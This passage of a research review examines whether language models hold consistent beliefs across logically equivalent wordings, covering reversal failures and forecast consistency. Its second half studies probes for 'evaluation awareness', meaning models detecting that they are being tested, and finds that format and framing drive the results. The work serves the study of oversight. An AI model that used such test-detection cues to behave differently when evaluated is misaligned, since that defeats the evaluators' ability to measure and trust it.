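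The difference between likelihood and belief matters for event sufficiency because likelihood depends on wording. "Paris is in France" is far more common than "It is false that Paris is not in France", although both are true in the same states. A probe that tracked likelihood would score them differently even if the model's beliefs were entirely event-based. An experimenter who finds that equivalent sentences get different scores should therefore check whether the difference persists when the model assigns the sentences equal probability.

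## How models answer logically equivalent questions

Few experiments compare probe scores for matched equivalent sentences, but researchers have put many such pairs to language models as ordinary questions. If we treat the stated answer as the readout, event sufficiency requires a model to answer equivalent questions the same way. Models sometimes fail to do this when they learned a fact in one form during training and cannot produce it in another. They also sometimes fail when the prompt contains all the information they need.

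### Facts learned in one order

The best-known failure involves identity statements. "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" and "The director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington" are true in the same states. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented 30 facts like this one, wrote 30 paraphrases of each with the name first, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The largest model produced the description from the name 50% of the time but never produced the name from the description. On facts trained with the description first, it scored 96.7% in the trained order and 0.1% in reverse.

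A model might fail to produce a name that it has partly learned, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probabilities of names after the description. The correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training set. By this measure, training on one sentence had taught the model nothing about its equivalent. But when the researchers put the fact in the prompt instead, the largest model reversed it every time, so the problem was in retrieving what the model had learned.

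The result was less extreme for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. The two questions are not always exactly equivalent, since a parent may have several children. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also notes that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B".

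The gap is much smaller in later models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They sampled eight answers to each question and counted it as answered correctly only if a majority of the gradable answers were correct, which limits the effect of sampling noise. Among facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it. Extended reasoning reduced the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models.

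Newer models may do better only because their training data contained these facts in both orders. In a controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders almost eliminated the difference. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on most facts in both orders and on the rest in only one. With ordinary next-token training, Gemma-3 4B still scored near zero on the reversals it had not seen. When they also trained it to restore hidden words, it scored 45% on facts about fictional celebrities, but 0% when the hidden words never included the name it later had to recall. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% by changing the training data. So the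 failure is avoidable, but ordinary training on one sentence does not reliably teach a model its equivalent.

### Equivalent wordings within one prompt

Retrieval cannot explain a mismatch when the prompt supplies the facts or the model has already retrieved them correctly. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 simple questions and four rewrites of each. For instance, they rewrote "Is the ground wet?" as "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined".

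| Model | Original question correct | All five versions correct | Question and double negation consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 96.0% |
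| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.0% |

The last column of Gu and Chen's table seems to give the share of pairs in which a model's two answers matched, which is what event sufficiency requires. Gu and Chen define it as the share in which both answers were correct, but GPT-5.4 with high reasoning scores higher there than on the original questions alone, which would be impossible under that definition. If the column does count matching answers, GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself on about 15% of double negations and about 28% of the pairs where a conditional was replaced by its contrapositive. For o4-mini, a model built for reasoning, the rates were 2% and 1%.

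Gu and Chen did not measure how often answers change when a question is repeated. However, rewriting questions in the passive voice changed only about 1% of GPT-5.4-mini's answers, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of the 15%.

More reasoning does not always help. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning answered "cannot be determined" to 24 of 50 questions about "all" and "some" and to 38 of their double negations, so it answered at least 14 questions differently from their double negations. All its answers other than "cannot be determined" were correct.

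Longer problems produce more inconsistency. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of facts and rules, asked about a conclusion, and then rewrote the rules using standard logical laws. For example, "if Carlos is good at soccer, he joins the club" can become "either Carlos is not good at soccer or he joins the club." Rewriting changed between 21.1% and 37.5% of the answers given by OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B. For each model, this was about 20 percentage points more than when the original question was repeated, so the model with the highest rate must have changed roughly one answer in six on a repeat.

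Liu and colleagues argue that the rewritten problems were not merely harder than the originals. Between two rewritten versions, 12.5% of o3's answers changed from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. These rates are similar, so neither version was much harder than the other. But both could still be harder than the originals, with o3 failing on different problems in each.

Qwen3-Next-80B's results are better evidence that wording itself affects answers. The model changed 2.6% of its answers when given the original problems again and 19.2% between two rewritten versions, although random variation may be higher on rewritten problems. Explaining the logical laws in the prompt had little effect on accuracy, which rose from 67.7% to 70.4% for Gemini and fell from 66.9% to 66.1% for Qwen.

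These problems change the premises and keep the question the same, so they do not directly compare two sentences in one context. We can make that comparison by treating each problem as a single conditional, "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion." The original and rewritten conditionals then express the same event. When the argument is valid, though, that event is Ω, so both conditionals are necessary truths, which are the hardest case for any finite agent.

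Other logical tests are easy to mistake for tests of equivalence. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, report that Llama2-7B accepted a conjunction while rejecting one of its parts. This violates closure under implication but does not violate event sufficiency.

### Probabilities that should match or sum

Asking for probabilities can reveal smaller differences than asking for yes or no. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models to forecast real events and tested ten relations between the forecasts. The table lists four of these relations and the rates at which o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed them on questions from prediction markets and from news articles. F(P) is the probability the model gives to P.

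| Relation | Requirement | Failures, markets | Failures, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q are paraphrases | F(P) = F(Q) | 56% | 53% |
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| P implies Q | F(P) ≤ F(Q) | 27% | 18% |
| Splitting "P or Q" | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 60% | 63% |

To score a failure, Paleka and colleagues imagine a trader who bets against the forecasts and calculate the profit that the trader can guarantee. If the model gives P probability p and "not P" probability q, the guaranteed profit is

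−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

A check fails when the trader's profit is at least 0.01, about the profit from forecasts of 50% and 60%. Forecasts of 2% and 94% also fail, although they add up to only four points less than 100%.

Of these four relations, only the paraphrase check tests event sufficiency by itself. The negation and splitting checks also assume that the probabilities of incompatible events add up, which an agent could violate while still having a fixed degree of belief in every event. o1-mini failed on paraphrases about as often as on negations, so its main problem may have been unstable probability estimates rather than negation. The threshold allows for small differences between runs but does not measure their size, so some failures may be sampling noise.

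Passing is not conclusive either, because a model that answered 50% to every question would pass the paraphrase and negation checks. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrects its answers using related questions. It became more consistent on the relations used for the correction but did not reliably improve on others.

More recent models do much better on a related task. In October 2026, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability. If a patient either has a condition z or does not, the probability of a symptom X should satisfy

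P(X) = P(z)P(X | z) + P(not z)P(X | not z).

The models had to infer the hidden variable from records in the prompt. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate incoherence from the effects of rewording. The most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, missed the required value by an average of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, equivalent to moving a probability of 50% by two and three percentage points. The most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200, so more reasoning did not explain the difference between models.

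This is encouraging for event-based content, because X is equivalent to "X and z, or X and not z", and the law requires the probability of X to equal the sum of the probabilities of those two parts. However, it does not directly compare equivalent sentences. *OptimismBench* (2026) provides similarly encouraging but indirect evidence. In English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never gave a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts, while Mistral Large did so 10% of the time.

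### Has the model misunderstood the sentence?

Stalnaker defends event-based content by arguing that an agent can believe an event without knowing that a particular sentence expresses it. Holliday illustrates this defence, known as the metalinguistic reply, with Nash equilibria. On this view, a model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" believes the event this sentence expresses, but does not know that the reversed sentence expresses the same one.

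The evidence does not favour this explanation of the reversal failure. GPT-3 reversed such sentences correctly when they were in its prompt, so it could apparently interpret both orders. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* separates understanding of inverse relations from the effects of word order and attributes the failure to word order.

Understanding the description "the director of *A Journey Through Time*" only requires knowing what someone would have to do to fit it. A defender might say that the model still doesn't know whom the description refers to, but that is ignorance about the film, which the reply was supposed to explain away.

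The metalinguistic reply is more plausible for double negation. GPT-5.4-mini answered singly negated questions consistently about 95% of the time, compared with 85% for doubly negated ones, and it may sometimes have lost track of the negations. An experimenter could check this independently by describing several situations and asking the model to pick those in which the doubly negated sentence is true. If the model picked the right ones and still answered the two questions differently, misunderstanding would no longer explain the mismatch.

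### Is the model divided?

Another reply is to divide the agent into fragments, each with its own event-based beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis recalled once believing that a street ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could hold all three beliefs because he never used them together. Similarly, a fragmented agent can have information available for one purpose but not another.

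The fragmentation reply fits the reversal failure well. Suppose the name "Daphne Barrington" activates a fragment containing the belief that she directed the film, while the description activates a fragment with no information about who directed it. Both sentences express the same event, which is believed in the first fragment but not in the second, so neither fragment treats equivalent sentences differently.

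This would also explain why multiple choice helps, because listing the correct name among the options can activate the fragment that has the information. Extended reasoning may work the same way, by bringing up the name before the model answers. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that even models trained to reverse facts seem to store the two directions separately. Elliott contrasts sentence-like representations with map-like ones, which capture some logical relations automatically. A map that shows Sydney northeast of Melbourne also shows Melbourne southwest of Sydney. If models stored facts this way, they would not need separate training to reverse them.

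To test the fragmentation reply, an experimenter has to keep the active fragment fixed. The experimenter could do this by mentioning several trained names, including the correct one, and then checking whether the model accepts each of the two sentences. If it accepted the sentence with the name first but rejected its equivalent under the same cue, the fragment itself would violate event sufficiency. The multiple-choice results suggest that models might pass this test, but Calderon and colleagues compared overall accuracy rather than matched answers.

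Double negation is harder to explain this way. "Is the ground wet?" and its double negation concern the same subject, and in Gu and Chen's example they follow the same premises, so the fragments would have to differ because of the wording alone. But if every wording can have its own fragment, the claim that each fragment has event-based content predicts nothing, because no fragment ever has to treat two equivalent sentences alike.

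Event sufficiency therefore remains testable only if researchers decide beforehand what counts as understanding a sentence and which cues select a fragment.

The 1998 theorem can still apply to a fragmented agent. If an agent believes an event whenever at least one of its fragments does, its belief is still a function of events, so event sufficiency holds for the agent as a whole. The agent may believe E in one fragment and F in another without believing their conjunction, but the theorem does not require closure under conjunction. The triviality result therefore follows if the other axioms hold.

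Estimates of a fragmented model's knowledge depend on how researchers combine its answers. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one of two tasks that closely resemble the fact's original context. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95–98% of the facts by this standard. A fact counts as known only if the model answers correctly for every phrasing and in both directions. By this stricter standard, the best models fail to recall at least a quarter of the facts without extended reasoning.

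### Does an answer show belief or only assertion?

Event sufficiency is about belief, but a model's answer is at most an assertion. Whether an assertion is appropriate often depends on its wording. For example, "it is not false that she is honest" suggests reservations that "she is honest" does not. A model might therefore believe two equivalent sentences equally but be more likely to assert one of them.

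Training can also make a model's answers differ from what it has learned. Berglund and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict what people would write, so a model could infer a reversed fact and not state it. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals. To check this, the researchers tested Llama models without such training and found the same difference between naming parents and naming children.

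Similarly, GPT-5.4 could be answering "cannot be determined" because it applies a stricter standard for giving a definite answer, while its beliefs stay the same. This would explain the cautious answers, but not why the standard differs between a question and its double negation.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) measures how far a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation are from summing to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the deviation was 0.293 when researchers read the probabilities from the model's first output token and 0.122 when the model stated a number. Both figures come from the same weights, so at least some of the incoherence depends on how researchers elicit the answer. Jev, a model that produces probabilities directly, had a deviation of 0.064, and its advantage remained after controls for repeat noise and double negation.

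Models' judgements do reflect a link between assertion and belief. Moore's paradox is that a sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 200 such sentences, attributed to a speaker called Robin. The models usually judged them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than contradictions. When Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance of the sentences rose by 40 percentage points, or by 53 with reasoning enabled.

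These judgements are about Robin, however, so they don't show that a model's own answers express its beliefs. Zheng and colleagues also asked the models what a speaker could say in various situations and, separately, which situation a speaker was in, given what she had said. The two sets of answers were not very consistent with each other. The models' written reasoning suggests that they were applying a rule they had learned about the paradox. Philosophers still disagree about whether language models can assert anything.

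A model's choices could help show whether an inconsistency lies in its beliefs or only in what it asserts. Paleka and colleagues' measure uses an imaginary trader, and the models never had to act on their forecasts. An experimenter could give a model a decision that depends on P, restate the decision using a sentence logically equivalent to P, and repeat each version to measure noise. If the model's stated probabilities for the two sentences differed but its choices did not, the inconsistency would probably lie in what it asserts. If its choices differed too, and it had shown that it understood both sentences, the case against event-based belief would be much stronger.

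## Probes for being tested and how they depend on the prompt

Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests a test, so researchers have looked for the distinction between tests and ordinary use in the model's activations. They often find it, but the direction they get and how well it scores depend heavily on the prompts they use. This dependence would be evidence against event-based content only if the prompts were logically equivalent, and mostly they are not.

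### Building and scoring a direction

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, set the pattern for later work. They built their main direction for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in three steps:

1. Write 203 questions about testing, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with the options "Yes" and "No".
2. Give the model each question twice, once with each answer filled in, and record the activations at the answer.
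3. Take the average activations for answers that imply a test and subtract the average for answers that imply ordinary use. The difference is the direction.

To score a new prompt, they computed the weighted sum at every token, as with a truth probe, and averaged the results. They tested the direction on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as testing and half as deployment. The AUROC was 0.816 at layer 23. A random direction scored 0.517, a classifier that used only the prompt's length scored 0.584, and one that counted special characters scored 0.598. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) later reported AUROCs above 0.7 for linear probes in six other open-weight models.

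Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the direction captures more than superficial cues, but their baselines were weak. They chose layer 23 because the direction did best there on the same 400 prompts, but tried the random direction only at that layer. Their other baselines, length and special characters, cover only two of many surface features. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that a classifier using only counts of individual words separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests, so the word "choices" suggests a testing prompt and "write" suggests a deployment prompt. The classifier had an advantage over the probe because it was trained on this dataset's labels. Still, a good score on these prompts is only weak evidence that a model represents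 anything more abstract than their format.

The direction's mistakes also suggest that it follows format. It often gave high test scores to user requests that resembled benchmark problems, such as "Find the three least common values in the given list." It classified 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading scenario as tests, but only 37% of a set of short role-play situations in which lying is advantageous. Nguyen and colleagues interpreted the high rates in most of their safety tests as a warning that these tests look artificial to models. But if the direction follows format, the rates measure only how much each test resembles a benchmark.

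### Crossing context with format

In most datasets, tests look like benchmarks and ordinary requests look like chat. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated context from format by collecting all four combinations, which correspond to the states TB, TC, DB and DC from the start of this report. The table shows the share of each group that each of two probes at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

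| State | Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB: test, benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| TC: test, casual format | First lines of dialogues from the benchmark MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| DB: deployment, benchmark format | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| DC: deployment, casual format | User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations | 0.0% | 0.0% |

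The standard probe was trained only on TB and DC, as in most earlier work. It classified nearly all of the rewritten user requests as tests and none of the casual test prompts, and results were almost the same at the other layers. Devbunova matched the lengths of the prompts in TB and DC, so the probe could not have just learned length. The probe did not respond to formality either, because it classified almost none of the user requests as tests when they had an academic tone but no benchmark template.

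Models' own judgements about these prompts also depend on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to distinguish tests from deployment prompts in the same dataset, and the best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Devbunova probed, scored 0.491 on this dataset, compared with 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts. Among prompts in benchmark format, it correctly identified more than 90% of the tests but almost none of the deployment prompts.

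### Did the paired probe learn context?

The paired probe, trained on all four groups, classified nearly every prompt correctly. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the difference between test and deployment. But the prompts used to check it came from the same four datasets as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the datasets instead.

If the activations for each dataset form a tight cluster and the four centres do not all lie in one plane, a linear probe can separate any two clusters from the other two. It could separate TB and DC from TC and DB just as well, although that grouping has nothing to do with testing. Training a probe on that grouping would therefore be a useful control. If its accuracy were similar to the paired probe's, the paired probe's success would show only that the model represents the four datasets differently.

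The perfect score on casual tests is the most suspicious result. Devbunova used only the first line of each MuTual dialogue and calls this an approximation of the original task. The first line of a conversation gives the model little evidence that it comes from a benchmark, so the probe probably recognised the style of these dialogues. The standard probe's score of 0% on them should not count against it, because a model cannot be expected to believe that a prompt is a test when nothing in the prompt suggests it.

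Devbunova also tried both probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, two datasets of harmful requests for safety testing that were not in either probe's training data. Neither probe classified any of the requests as tests. The model may represent such requests as coming from real users, but the result does not support the idea that the paired probe found a general representation of testing.

Nayan and colleagues provide better evidence that a probe can detect more than wording. They trained a probe on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested it on reworded versions of other prompts from that dataset. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even when the rewording reduced the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's own answers from 57.5% to 33.8%, so the probe did not depend on the exact wording. But a neutral paraphrase keeps the prompt's subject, which may be enough to separate the two classes in this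 dataset. The probe could therefore have tracked the subject instead of context.

### Format as a different event

Even if the standard probe detects only format, that is consistent with event-based content. In the four-state example, "this looks like a benchmark" expresses the event {TB, DB}. The standard probe is positive for almost every prompt in those two states and for none in the others, so it detects that event almost perfectly. Its 94.5% positive rate in DB counts as an error rate only if the probe is supposed to measure belief in {TB, TC}, the event that this is a test.

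It could also be measuring that belief. The imaginary network in the original example believes {TB, TC} in exactly the states TB and DB. The belief is false in DB, but this does not violate event sufficiency.

It may be reasonable for a model to believe that a prompt in benchmark format is a test. Suppose that 10% of the prompts a model receives are tests, and that half of all tests but only one in 1,000 user requests are in benchmark format. Out of 100,000 prompts, 5,000 are then tests in that format and 90 are user requests in that format, so a model that sees the format should be about 98% confident that the prompt is a test. When Devbunova rewrites a user's request as a multiple-choice question, the model's evidence changes, and event sufficiency allows a readout to change with the evidence.

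An experimenter could tell these two interpretations apart by keeping the benchmark format but giving another reason for it. For example, the prompt could explain that a student has pasted in old exam questions and wants help revising. A readout for benchmark format should stay high, while a readout for being tested should fall if the model accepts the explanation. This matters for unawareness because a network that represents only the format may be unable to distinguish testing from deployment at all, like the network used earlier to illustrate Fritz and Lederman's models. A network that infers a test from the format is aware that it might be tested, even if the inference is sometimes wrong.

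The event that a model tracks may also change with its size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, the format of the task and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. In models with 12 to 14 billion, the share was about 60%, and most of the other reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt. A separate analysis measured which tokens influenced the classification, and found that the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller Phi-3 model and about 45% in the larger one. This supports the first result without relying on stated reasons, which may not match what a model computes. If smaller models respond to a prompt's appearance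 and larger ones respond partly to its purpose, comparing their probe scores means comparing beliefs in different events.

A model can also respond differently to "this is not a test" and "this is deployment". Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its response whenever it takes a prompt to be an evaluation. It did so for 99.7% of MMLU questions. The rate fell to 0.1% when the system prompt added that the interaction was not an evaluation, but was still 98.3% when the system prompt instead described the interaction as deployment. Donnelly and colleagues point out that someone may evaluate a model that is already in deployment. The modeller therefore needs a state in which the interaction is both a test and deployment, so the two sentences express different events. The model's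 different responses to them do not violate event sufficiency, and a direction that contrasts tests with deployment may not match the one that contrasts tests with everything else.

### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

Noël tested how much the choice of contrasting prompts matters, using six texts that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, which gives 36 pairs. For each pair, Noël placed each text before the same tasks and took the difference between the average activations.

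Each of the 36 directions then received a score on the same 400 prompts that Nguyen and colleagues used. The score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 in any layer, so a score of 0.2 can mean an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3. This seriously limits the use of a direction as a readout of belief, because a high score does not guarantee that test prompts have higher values along the direction than deployment prompts.

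The table shows three pairs for four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5. All three pairs use the same test announcement, in which human supervisors watch the session live, and differ only in the description of ordinary use. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's size.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
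| An agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first description would conclude that larger models distinguish tests better, and one using the last would conclude the opposite. These correlations are fragile because each covers only four models. In the last row, the three larger models have almost equal scores, so the smallest model accounts for the whole trend. But the trends are not just noise from the choice of scoring prompts. When Noël recalculated them on separate halves of those prompts, the slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.78 across the 36 pairs.

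Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Both signs also appeared in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, although positive correlations were more common there (67% and 83%).

The directions also differ from one pair of framings to another. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. When Noël built a direction twice from the same pair of framings, using different tasks each time, the cosine similarity was 0.9995. It averaged 0.37 for directions built from different pairs, which corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees.

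Noël also found that 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all pairs, 39.9% was specific to the test announcement and 31.5% was specific to the description of ordinary use. These shares imply that the directions from two pairs have a cosine of about 0.27 if the pairs have neither text in common, 0.67 if they share the announcement and 0.59 if they share the description. The reported average is higher than 0.27, at 0.37, because each pair shares one text with 10 of the 35 others. Two research groups that write their own prompts will usually share neither text, so 0.27 is a better guide than 0.37 to how closely their directions would agree.

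With a fixed pair of framings, the choice of tasks hardly affects the direction, and a single task gives one with a cosine of 0.99 to the direction from the full set. The direction therefore largely reflects the difference between two particular paragraphs, including differences of style unrelated to testing. The contrasting questions of Nguyen and colleagues vary more in wording, and Noël found a cosine of only 0.14 between the direction from a single question and the direction from all of them. Averaging over many wordings makes the direction of Nguyen and colleagues less dependent on any one, though every question still has the same yes-or-no format.

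### How much of the score is due to the model

Researchers usually report a probe score as a property of the model. To find out how far it is one, Noël split the variance of the scores into parts due to the model, the framing, the scoring prompts and the interactions between them. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another, as in this invented example:

| | Framing 1 | Framing 2 | Average |
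|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The two models have the same average score, and so do the two framings. All of the variance comes from the interaction, because a different model scores higher under each framing. If model A instead scored 0.20 under both framings and model B scored 0.10 under both, all of the variance would come from the model.

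The real scores are much closer to the table than to the alternative. In the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and scoring prompts. A reliability coefficient shows what this means for ranking models:

reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models, F is the interaction between model and framing, I is the interaction between model and scoring prompts, and R is what remains. There are k framing pairs and n samples of scoring prompts. With one framing pair and one sample of scoring prompts, as in most studies, the reliability is 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding scoring prompts reduces only the I and R terms, so it can raise the reliability to 0.021 at most. Adding framings can raise it to 0.54.

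The 0.8% figure depends on which models are compared. If the four Qwen2.5 models represent testing about equally well, even a good instrument would measure little difference between them. The share of variance due to the model was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. However, similarity between the models would not explain the large interaction between model and framing, which exceeded the variance due to the model in all three families. Different framings therefore rank the same models differently.

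Results also depend on technical choices that published descriptions leave open, such as which layers to search, whether to ignore blank tokens and how to encode line breaks. When Noël added 12 implementations of the same published method to the analysis, differences between them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point, changing only the line-break encoding reversed the sign of a main result.

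### Opposite results about model size

Two earlier studies disagree about whether larger models distinguish tests better. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that scores rose with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They left Qwen models out of the main analysis, partly because these models had reportedly seen benchmark data in training.

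*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen and found no such rise. In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it went up and down with size and was lowest, at 0.690, in the 7-billion-parameter model. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the scoring prompts.

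Both published correlations fall within the range that Noël obtained from 36 framings of the same tasks. The two studies can therefore disagree without either being mistaken, but neither result holds for language models in general. Noël also attributes the disagreement to the framings. This is doubtful, because both studies built their directions from Nguyen and colleagues' contrasting questions and scored them on the same 400 prompts.

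The choice of models and unrecorded technical details are more likely causes. The studies share only the Gemma and Llama families, and they used different generations of each. Chaudhary and colleagues found that the score of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, depended substantially on the chat template, the markup that separates the user's text from the model's. Noël found two ways of formatting prompts in the notebook that Manek released, with no record of which one produced the published scores. Two released score files also appear to have their axes swapped, and the sign of the published trend depends on which orientation is right.

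Chaudhary and colleagues found a correlation of +0.60, and it was still +0.56 after Noël corrected for the advantage of picking the best of many layers. So the rise may be real for those models and prompts. Manek also reported that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones. This claim is less secure, because many layers have nearly equal scores. When Noël resampled the prompts, the best layer typically moved across about a quarter of the network, and in one case across 83% of it.

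The case for excluding Qwen is also weaker. Chaudhary and colleagues noticed unusually strong scores in Qwen's smaller models. If those models had memorised the scoring prompts, the pattern should appear under any framing, but Noël found that small Qwen2.5 models outscored large ones under only 18 of the 36 framings.

### What a meaningless direction scores

A direction unrelated to testing can still score above zero, because some layer will separate the two classes a little by chance and the method picks the best layer. Noël measured this effect with the contrasting questions Manek had used, choosing at random which answer to each question counted as implying a test. The resulting direction has no consistent meaning, but it is computed from the same activations in the same way.

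Across four Qwen2.5 models and both prompt formats, these meaningless directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, and the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. Only one model scored clearly higher than its meaningless directions under the first format, and two other models did under the second.

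This explains why the random baseline of Nguyen and colleagues looked so weak. They tried it at only one layer, but searched over 80 layers for their own direction. Their AUROC of 0.816 corresponds to a score of 0.316, well above any of these averages. But Noël did not run the control on their 70-billion-parameter model, so the fair comparison for their result is unknown.

Another check is whether a direction can predict which prompts the model takes to be tests. The section sign that Donnelly and colleagues trained into Qwen3.5-27B provides a label for each prompt. They built four directions from contrasting prompts on the original model and applied them to the trained one just before it began to reason. The median AUROCs over four datasets were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance. One direction reached 0.931 on a single dataset, but that dataset's prompts begin with one of two words,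 and that word alone predicts the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Probes trained on the original model's written reasoning did somewhat better, with a best median of 0.661.

The section sign may partly track a different event from the one the directions track. It tends to appear where the original model remarks that a prompt looks like a test question. It is slightly less common where the original model remarks on an evaluator's intentions, which is closer to what the contrasting prompts announce. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the trained model does respond to announcements. On HarmBench, its rate of using the sign rose from 5% to 94% when the system prompt described the interaction as an evaluation.

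### A violation or an unreliable instrument?

Noël's framings could show a violation of event sufficiency only if they expressed the same event, and they do not. The announcement in the table describes a trial with live human supervision. Others describe a certification, a leaderboard or a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. All are tests, but a certification need not have live supervisors, and a leaderboard is not a red-teaming exercise. To represent them, a modeller would split "test" into at least six states, and each announcement would rule out a different set.

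The descriptions of ordinary use are not equivalent either. One describes a private chat that nobody records, and another describes an agent whose output feeds into its next step. Contrasting live supervision with a private chat produces a direction that may reflect being watched more than being tested. An agent with purely event-based beliefs could easily have different activations for these contrasts, since the descriptions would give it different information.

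The 27.3% of variance that all the directions share is therefore the most interesting part for event-based content. It could reflect the event that all six announcements have in common, that the model is being tested, but it could equally reflect an official tone or the mention of people judging the model. A researcher could check by measuring how strongly this shared part appears in unannounced tests and in ordinary prompts written in the same official tone.

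The results show that measuring "evaluation awareness" with one pair of framings is an unreliable way to compare models. Noël limits this conclusion to the measurement and takes no position on whether models represent being tested. Reporting every framing's score would help. Noël estimates that a study needs about nine framings to rank models reliably if the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

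A single direction would not test event sufficiency, even if it were perfectly reliable, because equivalent sentences assigned the same score agree automatically. A test would need several directions, each derived from a different but logically equivalent announcement, such as "this is an evaluation" and "it is false that this is not an evaluation." Each announcement would need a matching denial for contrast, and the tasks would stay the same.

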